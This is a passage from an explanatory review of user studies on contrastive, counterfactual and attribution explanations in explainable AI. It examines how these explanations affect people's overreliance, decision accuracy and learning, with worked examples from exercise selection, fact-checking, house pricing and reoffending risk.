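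The explanation groups made slightly more correct decisions than the control group, but the differences were not significant. Persuasion alone could produce such a gain. If an explanation made people follow both right and wrong advice 15 percentage points more often, their accuracy with this system would rise by 5 points (⅔ × 15 − ⅓ × 15), even if they were no better at spotting its mistakes. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations led people to follow advice even when it was wrong, but they report only how often people followed advice overall, so the experiment doesn't measure overreliance.

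The experiment also can't isolate the effect of contrast, because both kinds of explanation were contrastive. The researchers would have needed another group that read only "a lower dose because the temperature is below 10 °C", without the second half of the rule. They also limited the advice to two options, partly to avoid choosing between several foils. With only two options, the second half of the rule is also a counterfactual explanation. The experiment does show that putting information into a contrastive form was not enough to make people good at predicting a simple system with six rules.

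### Contrast against attribution

None of these experiments had a group that saw attribution explanations. Omeiza argues that heat maps would hardly convey a clear message to a passenger, but did not show participants any. A direct test would be simple with the loan program from earlier. One group would see the points for refusal, another would see the differences between those points and the points for the smaller loan, and both would then predict the program's decisions on new applicants. Both charts would draw on the same table and could look alike. The experiments that come closer to comparing contrast with attribution changed much more than which points were shown.

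In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a method for explaining how a neural network classifies images. The method identifies a pertinent positive, which is a small part of the image that is enough by itself for the network to give the same answer. It also identifies a pertinent negative, which is something absent from the image that would change the answer if it were added. For a handwritten 3, the pertinent positive might be a few strokes of the digit, and the pertinent negative might be a horizontal line at the top right that would make it look like a 5.

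"Adding" something to a colour photograph is hard to define, because brightening a pixel doesn't necessarily add anything a person would recognise. Luss and colleagues define addition through named attributes, such as glasses or a moustache in a photograph of a face. To find a pertinent negative, their method searches for a realistic image that the network puts in another class. The search penalises images that lose an attribute of the original, gain more attributes than necessary or stray far from the original. The explanation consists of the attributes that the final image has gained.

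In a study with 200 people, Luss and colleagues compared this method with LIME and Grad-CAM, a technique that produces saliency maps from a network's internal signals. Participants rated the contrastive explanations as adding the most to their understanding, but the insulin experiment showed that such self-ratings may have no relation to what people can do.

The explanations also differed in content and format. LIME and Grad-CAM mark regions that are already in the picture, while a pertinent negative names something that is missing. Luss and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to their explanations going beyond the visual. Participants may therefore have preferred named attributes to coloured regions, regardless of contrast. Also, only the pertinent negatives involve contrast, and they are really counterfactual explanations. Pertinent positives mention no alternative.

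*Let the CAT out of the bag* (Chemmengath, Azad and colleagues, 2021) presents a related method for text, along with a behavioural test. The method explains why a model put a text in one category by making a small edit that moves it to another. It uses attribution to find the words that mattered most, and a language model proposes replacements. The method then selects an edited text that changes the category, reads naturally and alters only a few subtopics, which it lists. For example, a model classed the headline "Movie Studios to sue illegal film file traders" as science and technology. When the method changed "file" to "tax", the model classed the headline as business. The list showed that the edit had added entertainment and politics and removed cryptography.

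In two studies with 75 people in total, participants saw an explanation and had to work out how the model had classified the original text. They found this easier with the new method than with two earlier ones, GYC and MICE, and rated its explanations as more understandable. But GYC and MICE also explain a classification by editing the text, and no group saw attribution explanations, so the experiment only compared designs of the same kind. One comparison condition was the new method without its list of subtopics, which suggests that the list helped.

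The test was also easier than the one in the insulin experiment, because participants had an explanation of the text whose class they had to identify. If they read that an edit had removed cryptography from a headline, they could guess that the original was about technology without knowing how the model classifies other headlines. Hase and Bansal had designed their forward test to avoid this problem.

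Zhang and Lim (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, came closer to a comparison with saliency maps. They built a neural network that recognises emotions in speech and explained its answers in three ways. The first marked the parts of a recording that distinguished the predicted emotion from another. The second was a synthetic recording of how the voice would have sounded with the other emotion. The third compared the emotions by vocal cues that people can name, such as loudness and pitch.

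Zhang and Lim found in think-aloud interviews and a controlled experiment that the synthetic recordings were useful, and more so when the vocal cues accompanied them. The saliency explanations in the experiment were also contrastive but did not help, so the form of the contrast mattered. People could use a contrast that they could hear and put into words, but got little from one shown as highlights on a recording. The reported benefit is usefulness, which is different from being able to predict what the network will do with a new voice.

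## Contrastive explanations, decision quality and learning

Explanations can also teach people the task itself, so that they make better decisions without the AI, but AI advice often fails to do this. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina in which people who received AI recommendations with explanations did not get better at the task, although the explanations contained facts they could have learned from. One possible reason is that people skim the explanation and accept the answer. Another, suspected by Buçinca and colleagues, is that a unilateral explanation justifies the AI's answer without addressing the mistake the user was about to make. Their 2025 experiment tested whether people learn more when the explanation addresses that mistake.

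### Contrasting the AI's answer with a likely mistake

Participants chose exercises for fictional people. One of them, Natalie, is 62, retired and not overweight, and gets little physical activity. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. Participants had to pick the best exercise for her from seven options, including pilates, resistance training, boxing and swimming.

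The researchers built a simple model that gives each exercise a score for each person:

score = sum over all features of (weight × fit)

The features are whether the exercise is too hard or too easy for the person, whether it serves each of their goals, and whether it matches where and with whom they prefer to exercise. The researchers estimated two sets of weights, which determine how much each feature matters.

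The first set came from a kinesiologist (a specialist in human movement) on the research team, who ranked exercises for 12 fictional people, which gave 322 pairs of exercises to compare. The researchers looked for weights that would give the exercise the kinesiologist ranked higher in each pair the higher score. When they tested the method on people it had not been fitted to, it put 86% of pairs in the kinesiologist's order.

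The second set of weights was meant to capture how an average layperson thinks about the task. It came from 20 online workers without special training, who made a total of 100 choices. The weights correctly predicted 69% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The system then produced an explanation in four steps:

1. It took the exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights as the AI's answer. This is the fact.
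2. It took the exercise with the highest score under the laypeople's weights, leaving out the expert's choice. This is the foil, and it represents the mistake a layperson is most likely to make.
3. It calculated the weighted fit of both exercises on each feature, using the expert's weights, and subtracted one from the other.
4. It passed the features that differed to GPT-4, a language model, which wrote the explanation.

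For Natalie, the fact was pilates and the foil was resistance training. The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern of the explanation participants saw.

| Feature | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Builds muscle | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Improves flexibility | 4 | 0 | +4 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| In a group | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | +3 |

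Intensity and preferences cancel out, as the debts did in the loan example. According to the explanation for Natalie, resistance training may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility because it lengthens the muscles. The screen also presented resistance training as the exercise many people would choose.

The unilateral explanation listed all the reasons for choosing pilates, including that its intensity suits Natalie's fitness, that it builds strength and flexibility, and that she can do it indoors with a group. Someone inclined to choose resistance training could agree with most of this and still not see why pilates was better.

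### What people learned

Each participant chose exercises for 5 people without help, then for 14 people with whatever support their group received, and then for another 5 without help. The AI was right in 10 of the 14 middle cases, or 71.4%. The researchers assigned participants at random to one of five groups:

- One group had no AI.
- One group saw the AI's answer with a unilateral explanation.
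- One group saw a contrastive explanation with the predicted foil.
- One group saw a contrastive explanation with a foil drawn at random from the other six exercises.
- One group first gave their own answer, which then became the foil. If it matched the AI's answer, they saw a unilateral explanation.

The table shows participants' scores on the last 5 cases, adjusted for their scores on the first 5, and their overreliance in the middle 14.

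| Group | Score without AI afterwards | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| User's own answer as foil | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Random foil | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Unilateral | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| No AI | 0.32 | – |

People who had seen predicted foils learned significantly more than those who had seen unilateral explanations (p = 0.02). They averaged 0.47 on a five-question test, compared with 0.39 for the unilateral group, or 0.4 more correct answers per person. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). All three contrastive groups significantly outscored the group without AI, but the unilateral group did not.

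Participants whose own answer was used as the foil did not learn significantly more than the unilateral group, and their learning did not differ significantly from that of the group with predicted foils, even though their own answer should have been the ideal foil because the system did not have to guess what they were thinking. They also felt less competent and less free in their choices than participants who saw a predicted foil before deciding. Buçinca and colleagues had expected this, since earlier studies found that people dislike receiving AI advice after they have made up their minds.

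This group's answers provide a second sign of learning, because each participant made 14 choices before seeing the AI's. These choices improved during the experiment, and even the wrong ones tended to be higher in the expert's ranking as it went on. The group without AI showed no significant overall improvement.

The benefit may be larger for people who are more willing to consider evidence against their own views. Participants completed a questionnaire on this trait, called actively open-minded thinking, before the task. With predicted foils, those high on the trait scored 0.52 on the final test and those low on it scored 0.42. With unilateral explanations, the scores were 0.40 and 0.38. How much people enjoy hard thinking, which was measured separately, made no significant difference.

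### What could explain the gain

GPT-4 wrote both kinds of explanation, so the result does not come from comparing text with a chart. But for the same reason, the experiment does not show that contrastive explanations work better than LIME or SHAP. The system had already calculated how much each feature contributed to the score for pilates, so the researchers could easily have added a group that saw those contributions in a bar chart.

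The two kinds of explanation also differed in content. GPT-4 wrote the contrastive explanations from the result of the subtraction, which depended on the expert's weights. It wrote the unilateral ones from the AI's answer, the description of the person and a general list of what experts consider, without information on how the expert's weights applied to the case. The right answer on the final test was the exercise that scored highest under those weights. The contrastive groups had therefore read explanations based on the rule used to mark their answers, while the unilateral group had read explanations of why the exercise was suitable that GPT-4 generated without that rule.

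The contrastive groups also read more descriptions of exercises. An explanation of why pilates suits Natalie better than resistance training includes facts about both, so 14 such explanations described 28 options, counting repeats, instead of 14. With only seven exercises to learn about, the extra information could have helped people on the final test even without the contrast. Describing the two exercises separately might have taught them as much.

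The predicted foil gave participants extra information because it was always a wrong answer. When the AI was right, the foil was the most likely mistake according to the laypeople's weights. When the AI was wrong, the system gave that mistake as the AI's answer and used the next most likely mistake as the foil. In ten cases, participants with predicted foils therefore saw the most likely mistake ruled out, with a reason. Telling people about a common mistake would probably lead them to make it less often, whether or not the explanation took the form "this rather than that".

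The group with random foils helps separate these possibilities. Its explanations had the same form and also described two exercises, but the foil was usually not the most likely mistake. This group scored 0.41, only 0.02 above the unilateral group and 0.06 below the group with predicted foils. These scores suggest that most of the gain came from picking the right foil and little from the contrastive form. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The screen also presented the random exercise as one that many people choose, which was often untrue and may have made the explanations less convincing.

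Buçinca and colleagues argue that a random foil worked fairly well because all seven exercises suit the person to some extent. With medical treatments, a random foil might be absurd, so predicting the foil would have a larger advantage. They also think a model fitted to each user would do better than one model of the average layperson.

The experiment did not include the usual alternative, which is to use the AI's own second choice as the foil. In a check on 1,000 fictional people, this gave the same foil as the model of human thinking about 63% of the time. The model therefore changed the explanation in only about a third of cases, and the experiment can't show whether that was worth the extra effort.

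The comparison with the group without AI has a further weakness. Only in the groups with AI, the researchers removed people who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, because they might have misunderstood the task. People working alone average about 30%, so some honest participants without AI would have scored below 20%, and they stayed in the data. This makes all four kinds of AI support look better than they were. It matters less for the comparison between contrastive and unilateral explanations, because the same rule applied to both.

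The final test immediately followed the training, in a session that typically lasted about 14 minutes, so it is unknown whether participants would have remembered any of what they had learned a week later. The participants were online workers, and the task offered many simple facts to learn, such as which exercises improve flexibility. Buçinca and colleagues expect less learning in tasks such as hiring, which offer fewer such facts.

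### Decisions made with the AI's help

Contrastive explanations did not make people's decisions more accurate while they had the AI. Decision accuracy was 0.56 with predicted foils and 0.58 with unilateral explanations. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that users learned more "without sacrificing decision accuracy", but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.39 standard deviations to a gain of 0.10, so the data are compatible with either no loss of accuracy or a moderate one.

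Accepting every suggestion would have given an accuracy of 0.714, so all these groups did worse than the AI alone. They also followed the AI too readily when it was wrong, getting 14% of those cases right, compared with 29% for people working on the same cases without it.

Earlier studies had found that a second suggestion can reduce overreliance because it prompts people to consider alternatives. That did not happen in this experiment, possibly because of its design. When the AI was wrong, the predicted foil was also wrong, and usually a worse choice, so anyone who chose the better of the two would usually follow the AI. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether a contrastive explanation helps people catch an error when the foil is the right answer.

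Showing people a foil can also make them more likely to choose it. Among participants who rejected the AI's answer, those who had seen a foil were more likely to choose that exercise than those in the unilateral group, who had not seen it named. They chose it about equally often whether the foil was predicted or random, so merely showing the exercise seems to have increased its appeal.

When people had already given their own answer, the explanation was a direct argument against it. Other researchers have found that people over-rely less on advice if they decide first. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the contrastive explanation cancelled this benefit by being more persuasive. The insulin experiment is consistent with this, since contrastive explanations made people follow the system's advice more often.

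A small experiment published by Gentile, Donmez and Jamieson in 2023 had a more encouraging result. Gentile summarises it in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers. In a hydraulic maintenance task, 24 people had to decide whether to rely on a machine learning system's estimates of the equipment's condition. Normative explanations, which usually show what is typical for a given category, reduced the time people took and the workload they reported. Adding contrastive explanations also made people better at telling the system's correct estimates from its incorrect ones.

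This outcome was missing from the exercise experiment. But people received the contrastive explanations in addition to the normative ones, so they had more information as well as a different kind. Also, 24 participants are too few to measure the benefit precisely. A 2025 follow-up, also with 24 people, added counterfactual explanations, and Gentile describes the further improvements as minor.

### Arguing both sides of a claim

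Language models can easily produce another kind of explanation, which presents the case for each possible answer and leaves the user to decide. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, call this contrastive. Unlike the contrastive explanations described so far, it consists of two unilateral explanations with opposite conclusions.

The researchers asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, such as the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. The claims were hard because their writers had tried to fool readers. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. The study had five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims, and another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia. A third read a one-sided explanation, in which the language model GPT-3.5 gave a verdict with reasons. A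 fourth read two explanations by the same model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The last group saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

The model's one-sided verdict was correct for 78% of claims. The table shows the share of claims that participants judged correctly, split by whether that verdict was correct.

| Shown with the claim | Model's verdict correct | Model's verdict wrong |
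|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Arguing both sides of a claim largely removed the harm from wrong explanations, raising accuracy on the claims they covered from 35% to 56%. It also removed much of the benefit of correct explanations, lowering accuracy on the claims they covered from 87% to 73%. Both changes were statistically significant.

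People's accuracy is 21 points higher with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones when the model is wrong, and 14 points lower when it is right, so the two effects cancel out if the model is right 60% of the time. If it is right 78% of the time, the figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69% with two-sided explanations and 76% with one-sided ones. Unless people respond differently to a better model, two-sided explanations will compare less favorably as models improve. GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, which get more of these claims right but can probably also produce more convincing arguments for a false one.

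Two-sided explanations did not significantly outperform the Wikipedia passages either. However, people needed 2.5 minutes per claim with the passages, compared with 1 minute with a one-sided explanation.

Participants' comments show that in about 42% of cases they decided based on which of the two arguments was more convincing. This works only if the model's argument for the correct side is the more convincing one, which was not always true. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins. The refutation correctly placed him fifth, but the supporting argument repeated that he was third, and some participants believed it.

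In another 27% of cases, participants noticed that both arguments led to the same answer. Sometimes GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side as instructed, which revealed the correct answer. Some of the benefit of two-sided explanations therefore came from this failure. A more capable model that can argue for anything might not provide the same clue.

The two-sided group also differed from the one-sided group in that it did not see the model's verdict, so its members could not simply accept it. To find out whether the second argument itself helped, the study would have needed a group that saw both arguments and the verdict.

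Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, a page of design guidance for AI products, gives this two-sided format as an example of how to reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their actual users.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller has since gone further than contrastive explanations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) argues that AI systems should help people evaluate their own ideas instead of recommending an answer and justifying it. Miller calls this evaluative AI. The system may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The user then chooses an option to examine, and the system provides the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects influenza could ask which of the patient's symptoms support or count against that diagnosis, or which favour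 it over pneumonia.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people. Participants saw six facts about a house and had to say how likely it was that the price was low, medium or high. The system calculated how strongly each fact supported each of the three answers, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the fact if the answer is right ÷ probability of the fact if the answer is wrong)

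Suppose half of all high-priced houses have excellent construction, but only one in eight of the others do. The ratio is 4, so its logarithm, the weight, is positive and excellent construction counts as evidence for a high price. If excellent construction were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the weight would be zero. Like attribution, the measure gives each feature a score, but it is also contrastive because it compares one answer with all the others.

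One group saw the system's recommendation and the evidence about that answer. A second group saw the same evidence without the recommendation. The third, evaluative group could see the evidence about all three answers, also without a recommendation. Everyone judged 12 houses, which the researchers chose so that the system was wrong on half of them.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence about the recommended answer only | Evidence about all three answers |
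|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Same answer as the system when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Different answer from the system when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between people's confidence in an answer and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and people get them by being confident when they are right and unsure when they are wrong. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the other two groups. The improvement was small, and someone who stated 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25, better than the average in any group. However, the houses were a hard test because the system was wrong half the time.

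The middle column shows that the reduction in overreliance came from hiding the recommendation, which cut agreement with wrong predictions from 74% to 54%. Adding evidence about the other answers made no further difference to that agreement, but it did make people less likely to miss a correct prediction. Some of the remaining agreement may be coincidence, because people who never saw the recommendation can't have relied on it in the usual sense. A group without any AI would have shown how often people give the same wrong answer unaided.

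This also comes as close as any of these experiments to comparing attribution-like scores for one answer with the same kind of scores for several. But the people in the middle column did not know which price the evidence referred to, and Le and colleagues report that these participants often ignored it and relied on what they knew about houses. The third group's advantage could therefore come from the labels on its evidence. Gajos and Mamykina had found that people decided better and learned more when they received an explanation without the recommendation. Le and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment could more easily see how the explanation led to the answer.

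Compared with the group that saw recommendations, the evaluative group followed wrong predictions 21 points less often but missed correct ones 7 points more often. If everyone who departed from a wrong prediction chose the right price, the evaluative design would give more correct answers only when the system was right less than about 76% of the time. If just half of them did, the threshold would be about 61%. These thresholds apply to the number of correct answers, not to the Brier score, which also takes confidence into account.

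Evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it and there was strong evidence against a high price, but the price was high. Everyone in the evaluative group chose medium. In other cases, participants noticed that the evidence for two answers was about equally strong and inferred that the system was uncertain. People who saw a recommendation could not detect this uncertainty.

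*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find the same benefit. Participants saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. They received £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates, because Miller intended his approach for infrequent decisions with something at stake.

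The experiment had five groups, so it can separate the effects of evidence and recommendations better than the housing study can. One group had no AI, one saw only the AI's estimate, one saw only the evidence for and against a high income, and one saw both the estimate and the evidence. The fifth, the evaluative group, had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it. The evidence consisted of SHAP scores, shown as a bar chart and in words because pilot participants had not understood the chart alone.

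The group with the estimate and the evidence therefore received a standard attribution explanation, so the evaluative design was compared with the kind of method it was meant to replace. The evaluative design did not significantly improve decision quality. Participants engaged only superficially with the evidence, and Kornowicz found that they reasoned much like users of conventional AI advice.

The two experiments may disagree for several reasons. Le and colleagues showed some of the evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it and could decide without it. A task with two possible answers also leaves fewer alternatives to explore than one with three price bands. Finally, four estimates per person give a noisy measure, so a small benefit would have been easy to miss.

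*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes a more recent test with 290 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read texts and judged whether a particular theme was present. The first of five groups had no AI, and the second saw the AI's yes-or-no recommendation. The third saw the recommendation with an explanation and signs of how uncertain it was. The fourth saw the recommendation and could also explore other interpretations. The fifth explored the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. Unlike the housing experiment, this design can separate the effect of exploring alternatives from the effect of hiding the AI's answer.

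The study also separated two things that accuracy combines. Sensitivity is how well people can tell texts with the theme from texts without it, and the decision criterion is how readily they answer yes. Suppose one reader finds the theme in 90% of the texts that contain it and in 30% of those that do not, while another finds it in 70% and 10%. If half the texts contain the theme, both readers are right 80% of the time and have the same sensitivity, but the first raises more false alarms and misses fewer themes. As the study's title indicates, the designs differed in this kind of bias, not in performance. Such a difference could matter even if an explanation leaves accuracy unchanged, for example in disease screening, where missing a case is worse than a false alarm.

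## Counterfactual explanations compared with causal and attribution explanations

To build the contrastive explanations described so far, researchers had to choose a foil and work out which features separated it from the fact. Counterfactual explanations take less preparation because, for almost any model, a program can alter the input and rerun the model until the output changes. This is one reason many researchers treat counterfactuals as the practical form of contrastive explanation.

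### How a program finds a counterfactual

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debts, both in thousands of pounds:

score = income − 2 × debts

The model approves a loan if the score is at least 20. An applicant with an income of £24,000 and debts of £5,000 scores 14, so the model rejects the application. Any change that adds at least 6 points reverses the decision.

| Change | New income | New debts | Sum of the changes | Straight-line distance |
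|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income only | £30,000 | £5,000 | £6,000 | 6.0 |
| Cut debts only | £24,000 | £2,000 | £3,000 | 3.0 |
| Do some of each | £25,200 | £2,600 | £3,600 | 2.7 |

The program looks for the altered input x′ that gets the wanted output and is closest to the original input x:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to model(x′) = grant

Which option is nearest depends on how the designer measures distance. Cutting debts is nearest if the program adds up the changes in pounds, while the mixture is nearest if it uses straight-line distance. A designer might instead measure each change against how much applicants usually differ. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, raising income takes 0.6 of a typical difference and cutting debts takes 1.5, so raising income is the smaller change.

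No simple formula gives the nearest change for a neural network, so programs have to search for it. Designers also try to change few features and to make sure the new input produces the wanted output. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* that an applicant who meets the stated terms and is refused again has wasted time and effort.

VanNostrand and colleagues describe a counterfactual explanation as an answer to "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q is what the user wanted. Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021), in *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, go further and define a contrastive explanation as a collection of counterfactuals. Proponents argue that counterfactuals comply with European data protection law and show people how to get a better decision. Researchers had proposed over 100 ways of generating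 counterfactuals when Warren, Keane and Byrne published *Features of Explainability* (2022). They cite a review of 117 papers on the subject, of which 21% reported any test with users and about 7% tested the property the method was meant to improve.

The nearest change may not be the alternative the user had in mind. An applicant earning £24,000 whose colleague got a loan on £30,000 may wonder why the lower income was not enough, but a program that picks the smallest change in pounds will mention only debts. If the possible outputs are refusal, a smaller loan and the full loan, the nearest change might lead to the smaller loan when the applicant had hoped for the full one. A designer can set the wanted output in advance, but only if they know what it is. The applicant also learns nothing about the features that stay the same, because "You would have got the loan with debts of £2,000" can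 be true however much or little income counts.

### Predicting the system's decisions

Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals teach people how a system decides. They showed 127 people a simulated app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used a standard formula with five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. The researchers made each counterfactual by changing one feature in steps, such as one unit of alcohol or 15 kg of weight, until the app's decision changed.

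Participants judged 40 cases. After each answer they saw the app's decision and, in two of the three groups, an explanation. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. The accuracy figures below cover both rounds.

| Group | Content for a man over the limit | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 3 units instead of 4 would have put him under | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
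| Causal | He is over because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| No explanation | He is over | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People who read counterfactuals predicted the app's decisions significantly better than people who read no explanation (p = 0.003). The group that read causal explanations did not differ significantly from either of the others. The gain from counterfactuals was small, at fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. All three groups scored closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to 100%.

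The counterfactual also contained more information. Participants who read that 3 units would have been under the limit learned that the boundary for this man was between 3 and 4, while the causal explanation only repeated a number already on the screen. Counterfactuals still did not significantly beat causal explanations, although a study with about 40 people per group could easily have missed a difference of 2 points.

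Ratings separated the two designs much more clearly. Participants were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more.

Participants were better at judging cases by gender or stomach fullness, which are categorical features with two values each, than by weight, units or drinking time, which are continuous. They also improved between the two rounds on the categorical features but not on the continuous ones. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values explains the difference, since drinking time had 60 in their materials. The pattern was similar in all three groups, so it doesn't show that counterfactuals work especially well with categorical features. But it gives designers a reason to prefer "if your credit rating had been good instead of bad" to "if your credit score had been 4.6 instead of 3.4". Existing methods convert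 categories into numbers and treat both kinds of feature alike.

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with a similar task, on both a familiar and an unfamiliar subject. Participants studied cases with the AI's decisions and explanations, judged how helpful each explanation was, and then faced new cases. According to *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025), counterfactuals improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne propose that a counterfactual makes people think about the facts and the alternative together, which takes more effort than thinking about the facts alone but gives them more to reason from.

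Neither of these studies included attribution explanations. Wang and Yin compared them with counterfactuals on a subject participants knew something about, reoffending, and one they did not, types of forest. VanNostrand and colleagues report that both kinds of explanation improved tested understanding by similar amounts on reoffending, and that the only gain on forests was that people who saw counterfactuals felt they understood more. Upadhyay and colleagues read the same experiment as favouring attribution, which on the familiar subject also made people more aware of the model's uncertainty and helped with trust. Neither reading supports the idea that counterfactuals explain a model better than attribution.

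Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared counterfactuals with explanations based on features, rules and examples. Participants reported understanding the counterfactuals less well than the feature-based explanations (p = 0.015). This difference in perceived understanding doesn't show that people made worse decisions with counterfactuals.

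### Counterfactuals against SHAP in judging reoffending risk

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) provides the most direct comparison of counterfactual and attribution explanations in a decision task. The researchers used records of real US defendants and trained a model to score each one's risk of reoffending from 0 to 10, based on age, criminal history and current charge. Each of the 559 participants gave their own risk scores for 30 defendants. They also saw each defendant's race and gender, which the model did not use.

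Ibrahim and colleagues assigned participants to six groups. One saw only the defendants' records, and another also saw the model's score. Two groups saw the score with SHAP explanations, which listed, in order of importance, the features that raised or lowered the risk. The other two saw three counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that generates several different altered inputs. If the model's score was above 5, the counterfactuals described changes that would have made the defendant low risk. If it was 5 or below, they described changes that would have made the defendant high risk.

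In each pair, one group received a fuller version and the other a reduced one. The reduced SHAP list included only the strongest feature in each direction, and the reduced counterfactuals could change only age, prior convictions and the seriousness of the charge.

The researchers measured accuracy with a score based on the Brier score, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. The model scored 0.80. They then calculated how much of the gap between unaided people and the model each kind of help closed:

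gain = (score with help − score unaided) ÷ (model's score − score unaided)

| Help | Accuracy score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score alone | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Full SHAP list | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Reduced SHAP list | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Varied counterfactuals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Reduced counterfactuals | 0.74 | 0.38 |

All five groups that saw the model's score did better than unaided people and worse than the model. No explanation significantly improved performance over showing the score alone, and the average gain was smaller with each explanation than without one.

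Ibrahim and colleagues also examined reliability, which they define as how well people judge their own performance and the model's, and whether they weigh the model's advice accordingly. With varied counterfactuals, people who had seen the model perform well rated it as more accurate, but fairness ratings did not match how equally the model had treated black and white defendants in the cases people saw, measured by how often it wrongly scored them as high risk. With the full SHAP list, fairness ratings did match the model's record, but accuracy ratings did not. In every group, including the one shown only the score, people relied more on the model when it was more accurate but did not adjust their reliance for how fair it was.

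The two strengths are tentative findings because each depends on a single result with p < 0.05 among 25 tests of reliability, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

When the model was wrong, varied counterfactuals were the only explanation that significantly improved people's scores compared with seeing the model's score alone. One participant's comment suggests how they could help. This participant usually lowered the score if a defendant was close to the age at which the AI would have given a lower one. Unlike a ranked list of features, a counterfactual can show that a small change in the input would have changed the model's decision.

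Lee and Chew, cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, similarly found that clinicians and laypeople over-relied less on wrong AI assessments of a physical condition with counterfactuals than with feature-based explanations. Although counterfactuals helped when the AI's advice was wrong in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, they did not raise overall accuracy. Professionals may also ignore counterfactuals. In interviews by Yacoby and colleagues, which Upadhyay and colleagues also cite, judges at first misread counterfactual explanations of pretrial risk scores, then disregarded them and relied on their own expertise.

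No explanation significantly reduced racial bias in participants' own predictions. In every group, participants lowered the model's scores more for black defendants than for white ones. The difference was 0.15 points with the model's score alone and 0.59 with varied counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected algorithms to be biased against black people and corrected for it, so the larger adjustment may reflect an attempt at fairness. This adjustment did not make the errors in their predictions significantly more equal for black and white defendants.

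Participants had more objections to the counterfactuals than to the SHAP lists. One complained that they showed what would have changed the algorithm's decision "but not why it decided the way it did". Others found the changes far-fetched, such as very different ages or unrelated crimes. DiCE had generated the examples at random to make them varied, so they often did not show the smallest change that would alter the decision. They also concerned the boundary at 5, while participants had to choose a score from 0 to 10. The results therefore apply more to counterfactuals as DiCE produced them for this task than to the best that a designer could produce.

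### Ranges of qualifying values

A user can't tell from a single counterfactual how the model would treat any other input. An applicant who learns that the model would approve an income of $854, with the other details unchanged, still doesn't know what it would decide at $800 or $900. VanNostrand and colleagues compared single counterfactuals with ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. Their method guarantees that the model will approve any application that falls within all the stated ranges.

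The researchers gave 252 people explanations of 12 loan refusals, either as points or as ranges. After each one, participants said which change would be most likely to win approval, whether the model would approve a new application, or which feature of an approved application would be riskiest to change. They also varied the format of the explanations, using a table, a sentence or a set of number lines.

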